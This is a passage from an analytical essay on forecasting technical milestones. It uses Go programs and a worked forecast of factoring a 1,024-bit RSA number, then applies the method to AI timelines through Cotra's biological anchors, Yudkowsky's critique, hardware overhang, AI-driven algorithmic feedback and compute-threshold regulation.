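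If a program keeps getting steadily stronger with more search, that suggests hardware alone will eventually be enough. Before AlphaGo, doubling the search added roughly 100 Elo points to a Go program. In early 2012, Zen was about four KGS ranks, or 920 points, short of the top professionals. Closing that gap would have taken about nine doublings, or until 2021 at one a year and 2030 at one every two years. This estimate was right that a win was coming, but its date was too late because algorithms improved too. KataGo, however, kept losing most games to the ring attack even with vastly more search, so hardware alone did not look like a practical fix.

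Being able to check answers quickly helped in Go, where programs could use the rules to score their games against themselves. Factors are even easier to check. As Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out, anyone can confirm a proposed factor with one division. Large numbers remain hard to factor, though, because a wrong factor gives no hint about how to find the right one, whereas a Go program wins some of its games and can learn from them. AlphaFold succeeded without a quick check because it could learn from structures that laboratories had already measured.

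It therefore matters how much error a problem tolerates. A Go program can win with moves slightly worse than the best, but an almost correct factor is useless. Angry Birds allows plenty of poor shots and comes with its own simulator, but AI was still slow to reach the survey's milestone for it, perhaps because hardly anyone funded the work.

Competition between research groups is good evidence that ordinary progress will continue, but much weaker evidence that a particular barrier will soon be overcome. By the end of 2015, several groups, including Facebook's, were improving Go programs with neural networks, so success did not depend on DeepMind alone. Groups have also competed on SAT for decades, and their programs keep getting faster, but no group has found a polynomial-time algorithm.

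A well-funded entrant can make a problem tractable years earlier, as Google did with Go. But IBM, despite its funding, did not get its protein-folding machine up to the planned speed on time. Neural networks had already shown promise in Go before AlphaGo's first professional match, while IBM's plan depended on a machine that nobody had built.

These examples come from cases whose outcomes were already known, and nobody seems to have measured how often each sign is a false alarm. Measurements of the computation needed at several problem sizes are the most useful of the six signs, because a forecaster can enter them directly into the trend model.

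### A worked forecast: factoring a 1024-bit number

In RSA encryption, anyone who factors a large public number can calculate the private key. The numbers in use today usually have at least 2,048 binary digits, or bits. No one has yet publicly used ordinary rather than quantum computers to factor a 1,024-bit number (309 decimal digits) that is the product of two large, randomly chosen primes, but the first such factorization is close enough to forecast.

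Factoring records advanced quickly in 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computation at about 4,900 days on one graphics processor, worth about $414,000. Lu used the number field sieve, an established method, and AI programming agents helped him adapt existing software to graphics processors. He estimates that this made sieving, the longest stage, about ten times cheaper. Later that month, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026), Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with help from the company's model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips.

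The cost of 1,024 bits follows from three figures:

1. The previous record, RSA-250, took about 2,700 core-years, meaning years of work by one processor core. Emmanuel Thomé, who was on the team that set it, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much, or 8,100.
2. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) gives 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years for a 1,024-bit number. That is 62 to 123 times as much as RSA-260.
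3. At Lu's prices, the same multiples come to roughly $25 million to $50 million.

The formula for the number field sieve gives a multiple of about 79, which is within that range. With 2,048 chips of the kind Lu used, the work would take five to ten months. The least certain part is the final stage, solving a system of equations, which is hard to spread over many chips. The system had about 656 million rows for RSA-260 and would be much larger for a 1,024-bit number.

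The value of R therefore depends mainly on who is paying. For a, the earlier estimates for factoring range from an 80-fold to a 10,000-fold gain over two decades, or about 1.25 to 1.6 a year. With g at 1.35 and a constant budget, the waits in years are:

| Budget | Hardware only | a = 1.25 | a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | 14–16 | 8–9 | 5–6 |
| $2 million | 8–11 | 5–6 | 3–4 |
| $10 million | 3–5 | 2–3 | 1–2 |
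| $50 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the same formula, Weis's number should have taken about 2.6 times as much computation as Lu's, or roughly $1 million at Lu's prices. Large AI companies could afford $50 million, but whether one of them will spend it on a number with no practical use depends on publicity and curiosity.

Several of the signs are present. The work required grows with size in a well-understood way, and more than one group is working on the problem. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, for example, describes a program that factors entirely on graphics processors and has run on more than a million of their cores. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers in San Diego and France, found a way to share work when factoring many keys of the same size. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that this method reduces the work for each further 1,024-bit key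 by a factor of about 30 on average. It saves much less on the first key, which is what this forecast concerns.

A better method could also arrive. Since RSA was invented in 1977, two new methods, the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve, have transformed the factoring of such numbers. Two in 49 years gives a λ of about 0.04 per year. Starting the count in 1981 and including that year's invention of the quadratic sieve would inflate the rate, because the start date would have been chosen to match a success. The lack of another such method since 1990 is a reason to lower the estimate, and recent AI results are a reason to raise it, so 0.02 to 0.1 is a reasonable range.

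If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the chance that the known method succeeds and q is the chance that a sufficiently better one is found. The values of p below are judgements about how much people will spend. The values of q use λ = 0.04, counting from the end of November 2026. The ranges in the last column allow for different views of both p and q.

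| By the end of | Known method (p) | New method (q) | Either | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 4% | 23% | 10–40% |
| 2031 | 70% | 18% | 75% | 55–90% |
| 2036 | 90% | 33% | 93% | 80–98% |

That puts the even-odds date around 2029 or 2030. News of a funded attempt should immediately move the estimate earlier, while a failed attempt at the final stage should move it later.

Changing the target can matter as much here as it did in Go. Researchers have already forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key, using 1,380 core-years instead of the 500,000 or more that factoring would take. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* explains that the attack works only against "textbook" RSA, and only if the attacker can first send a huge number of queries to a device that holds the key. Anyone who used the computing time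 needed for factoring to forecast when 1,024-bit signatures could be forged would have predicted too late a date.

The trend model gives a very different answer for 2,048 bits. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking such a key would take about 10¹⁰ times as much effort as RSA-260. It would come within Lu's budget in 77 years with better hardware alone, 44 with a = 1.25 and 30 with a = 1.6. In late November 2026 there were rumours that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 or found a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring. Business Standard's *Explained* calls the claim unverified. CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* reports that Kobeissi, a cryptographer who says he has read the result Anthropic was about to publish, told his followers that it does not concern RSA. Even a polynomial-time algorithm might be too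 slow for numbers of this size. But if a practical one has a λ of only 0.01, the chance of a break within ten years is about 10%, nearly all of it from a method that nobody has yet published.

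## What do these gains imply for forecasts of AI?

A forecast of when someone will factor a 1,024-bit number can start from a good estimate of the computation required. Nobody has such an estimate for AI that matches people at most intellectual work, because nobody knows which method will produce it. Because evolution produced human intelligence, some forecasters have estimated how much computation it would take to simulate evolution and used the result as an upper bound on the computation needed.

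### How much computation did evolution use?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, started from the number of nerve cells, or neurons, in the world:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴, and other animals might add a factor of ten.
2. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1 FLOP in a model that lumps many neurons together, and about 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one.
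3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life did.

They concluded that the computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, though multiplying the three steps gives 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), using worms instead of insects. She assumed that our typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second. With 10²¹ of them alive at once, their nervous systems together performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons evolved, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

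Shulman and Bostrom give a speed and Cotra gives a total, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But at the low end, the first two steps above also give 10²⁵ FLOP for each second of evolution, so the estimates agree if simple models of neurons are good enough. If they aren't, the total could be up to ten billion times higher. A later critique, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, suggests 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which is a small change by comparison.

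Evolution tried almost none of the possible genomes, so strictly it was not a brute-force search. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of information, so the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. People use the evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP much as they used 10³⁶⁰ for Go, as the computation needed by the crudest method anyone can describe, but it estimates the work in a search that succeeded.

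That work could still be much more than an engineer would need. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of the work went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal before. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could easily avoid such waste, but they could not tell whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

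The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, and it ignores the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved, and this would be true even if it evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In that case, a simulation as large as Earth's whole history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom find that this objection is weakened or defeated, depending on unsettled questions about what people can infer from their own existence.

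### Why Cotra treats it as a rough upper bound

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which would have an enormous economic effect, such as raising world growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. She estimated about a 90% chance that developers with suitable data could train it using 2020 methods and no more computation than evolution used.

Her main reason is that machine learning already needed far less computation than evolution for some of the same abilities, such as recognising objects. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than evolution used in one second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Cotra also notes that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to train a network more than 100 million times larger than those of 2020. Few experts have thought about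 what such a network could do, so she doubts that anyone can be confident it would fail. She accepts that someone could reasonably put the chance of failure at 25% instead of 10%.

The evolution estimate is only the highest of her six starting points. Three of the others assume a network somewhat more powerful than a human brain, and differ in how long the network has to wait to find out whether an action worked:

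| Starting point | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
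| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms. She arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the amount of computation one method uses is nearly worthless as evidence about how much another needs. He notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts of power, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about it.

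His example of a failed forecast is by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, so human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then. Moravec's hardware forecast was off by only about two years, but he had no way to predict how much people would know about using the hardware.

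The history of protein folding supports Yudkowsky's argument. IBM's estimate for simulating one protein, however precise, would have been a poor basis for forecasting AlphaFold, because AlphaFold used a different method.

Yudkowsky also checked Cotra's model against the past. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky wrote that, if so, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. The types of network used before the transformer should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its computation.

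Neither seems to be true. By the rough estimate given earlier, Crazy Stone would have had a rating of about 2,520 with as many ordinary processors as the largest AlphaGo. Sixteen times as many would add perhaps 400 points, which would still leave it 200 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The programs of 2006 were several ranks weaker than Crazy Stone. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computation as a transformer at the scale of 2017. Both results rest on extrapolation, but they differ greatly from what Cotra's rate implies.

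### Does a loose bound still constrain?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting bounds, as he explains in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he complains that Yudkowsky gives the impression that Cotra assumed AI would come from today's machine learning. An upper bound doesn't need that assumption. If one method would work with 10⁴¹ FLOP, developers will not need more than that, though they may first find a method that needs less.

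Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. His imaginary opponent pointed out that if Cotra's figures were predictably too high, as Yudkowsky believed, then they were upper bounds. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that", but answered that a bound holds only if the method would work at all, which he doubted. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

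So far that suspicion looks wrong. Alexander (2026) finds in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that performance has mostly kept improving with scale as expected, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The biggest change since 2020 was that models began to use much more computation while answering, but Alexander doesn't think this change is large enough to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

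Even a valid bound on computation gives a useful date only if effective compute keeps growing. Going from 10²³ FLOP, about what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020, to 10⁴¹ requires a 10¹⁸-fold increase. With a constant budget and hardware improving 1.35-fold a year, that would take 138 years. If algorithms also improve 1.3-fold a year, roughly Cotra's assumption, it would take 74 years. Provided progress continues, the bound is therefore evidence against forecasts that human-level AI is many centuries away, but not against forecasts that it will arrive next year.

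Another reply is that Cotra's model already includes algorithmic progress. Alexander noted in 2022 that a program could in principle play Go by searching the whole tree, so any discovery about how to play well is just a more efficient way of doing something already possible. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help to choose a rate of algorithmic progress. Measured against brute force, the gain in Go was a factor of more than 10³⁵², while Cotra based her rate on steady improvements on problems that computers could already handle. She separately considered breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, but it is hard to estimate how often these happen, and trends in image recognition can't show it.

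### How much the algorithmic rate moves the date

If methods become three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as a run of about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods.

The next table shows how many years after 2020 the largest training run would reach four of Cotra's medians. It starts from 10²³ FLOP and assumes that physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data. The columns differ only in a, the yearly factor for algorithms.

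| FLOP needed, in 2020 terms | a = 1.3 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| 10³⁸ | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| 10⁴¹ | 27 | 17 | 12 |

In the second row, which uses Cotra's favourite starting point, raising a from 1.3 to 3 moves the date from 2037 to 2031, and raising it to 10 moves the date to 2027. Even the evolution estimate, which was meant as a distant upper limit, gives dates in the 2030s at the two faster rates. The top right entry is 2025, but no AI has yet had the economic effect Cotra was forecasting, so either a is below 10 or the task needs more than 10³¹ FLOP.

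Cotra's forecast was most wrong about the rate of algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. She had started from the finding that the training compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. She had also warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

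John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of Tom Davidson's model, and the predicted date became 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was basically sound. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Crox chose the corrected inputs after people could see how fast AI was improving. Yudkowsky had predicted that someone would find a trend that fitted in hindsight, and that nobody could say beforehand which one.

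Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra's model used a single value for algorithmic progress instead of a range. A range would at least have shown how much the forecast depended on this value. Using a single value made the forecast too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many people now expect.

The rate matters even more once companies can't increase their spending. Suppose the remaining gap is then 100,000-fold and hardware improves 1.35-fold a year. Closing the gap takes about 20 years if a is 1.3, eight years if it is 3, and four if it is 10. But a would probably fall. If many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, part of the measured progress came from the growth in spending and would slow with it. A forecaster who keeps a at 3 after spending stops growing may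 therefore be counting gains that require a bigger budget.

Some newer forecasts extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, instead of using a separate rate for algorithms. According to Alexander, that length was approaching one day in early 2026. AI Futures, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Reaching that range from an eight-hour day would take about four to six doublings, or 16 to 24 months if the length doubles every four months. This trend combines the effects of better algorithms, more training and more computation per answer, so by itself it can't show what would happen if one of them slowed down.

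Forecasts from expert panels, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, are also hard to adjust. A median date does not show how fast the experts expected algorithms to improve, so nobody can correct that assumption and recalculate the date the way Crox did with Davidson's model.

### The hardware-overhang argument

Hardware keeps improving while people look for a better algorithm. If the algorithm arrives late, machines may be far more powerful than it needs, and capability can jump without anyone building a new computer.

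Suppose a missing idea would reduce the computation needed to train human-level AI to 10²⁷ FLOP. If a developer finds it when the largest affordable training run is 10²⁷ FLOP, they can only just train the system. If someone finds it five years later, and the largest affordable run has grown 3.6-fold a year, the first system could use about 600 times the minimum computation.

The machines that train a system can also run many copies of it. Cotra's middle estimate is that a transformative system would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A developer who trained one with 10³¹ FLOP in 100 days could run more than 100 million copies on the same machines. If training took 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period, the machines could run about 12,000 copies.

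An overhang can last for years. By the estimates given earlier, home computers were powerful enough to run the later chess programs about a decade before those programs existed, and the same was true of the largest supercomputers for Go.

If most algorithmic gains in language models exist only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a new algorithm is unlikely to let someone with a few old chips catch up with the leaders. But the later an algorithm is discovered, the bigger the jump for the owners of the largest machines. Moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, but at least 352-fold at the scale of 2023, so the transformer's arrival would have been much more abrupt if nobody had thought of it until 2023.

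An overhang is less likely if finding the algorithm also takes a lot of computation. Researchers then can't test the idea until machines are large enough, so the discovery comes soon after the hardware does, with little computing power to spare. Neural networks had existed for decades before AlphaGo, but training them well enough for Go took hardware that earlier researchers didn't have. A large overhang needs either an idea that people could have tested on small machines but missed, or something that keeps them from using the hardware they have. For example, a ban on large training runs could create an overhang if companies kept buying chips during the ban.

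### Would AI that improves algorithms speed itself up?

So far people have found most of the better algorithms. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement could help them find the next one sooner. Yudkowsky recalls raising this with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace for decades after computers matched human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this made no sense, because human thought produces Moore's law, and researchers who think thousands of times faster should produce faster progress.

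Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles how fast it can do research. If each doubling takes m times as much research as the one before, it takes m/2 times as long.

If m is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the process. If m is 3, the first three doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

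In 2023, Davidson added a feedback effect to Cotra's model, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. That shift is large, but smaller than the one from correcting the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI's self-improvement had barely begun to have effects, so it can't explain why Cotra's dates were too late.

The main argument against rapid acceleration is that research also needs experiments, which take time. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinkers would only double its speed. If experiments take a tenth of the time, the limit is tenfold. Running more AI researchers on the same chips would also leave less computing time for experiments.

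Gundlach and colleagues give two reasons to take this seriously. The first is that the computation used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and they suggest that this growth, more than the passage of time, may explain most algorithmic progress. The second is a clear case of small experiments misleading researchers. Advice from 2020 was to put most extra computation into larger networks, and later work traced this mistake partly to the small size of the networks tested. A thousand AI researchers limited to networks of that size could have made the same mistake sooner.

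But small experiments can reveal a lot if researchers measure how performance changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues used networks with no more than 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, and still found that transformers gain more than LSTMs from extra computation. AI researchers could run many such tests and save the large machines for the best candidates. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. The shortage of computation would therefore slow the feedback loop but not necessarily prevent it, and the size of the slowdown depends on how well small experiments predict results at larger scales.

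### Rules based on training compute

Algorithmic progress also weakens rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the size of a training run sometimes serves as a proxy for risk, and that it was a major focus of the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order. Officials can count chips and operations more easily than they can measure how dangerous a system is.

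Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because a system trained with that much compute could be dangerous. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer can build an equally capable system with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP five years later. If they become ten times as efficient every year, 10²¹ FLOP would be enough. The rule would still cover the largest new systems, but developers could reach the capability that prompted it with far less compute than the threshold.

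Lowering the threshold every year would solve this in theory, but the rule would then apply to far more people. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $92,000 in five years, which thousands of companies and universities could afford.

Algorithmic progress also makes it harder for countries to check that others are keeping to an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which operators record what a data centre's chips have done and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. If a country's chips can perform 10²⁸ FLOP a year, inspectors have to account for 99% of that to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year, they would have to account for about 99.99% four years later. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic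 progress among the core difficulties of verification, along with methods that spread one training run over many small data centres.

If gains depend on scale, the threshold may lose effectiveness more slowly than this, since small training runs would benefit less than large ones. Distilling a large model into a small one has the opposite effect. A threshold on training compute also doesn't account for what people add afterwards, such as tools or longer reasoning. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover later training and everyday use as well. They would prefer to base permission on a safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe, but they use compute thresholds as a stand-in because the science of AI safety isn't yet developed enough for safety cases.
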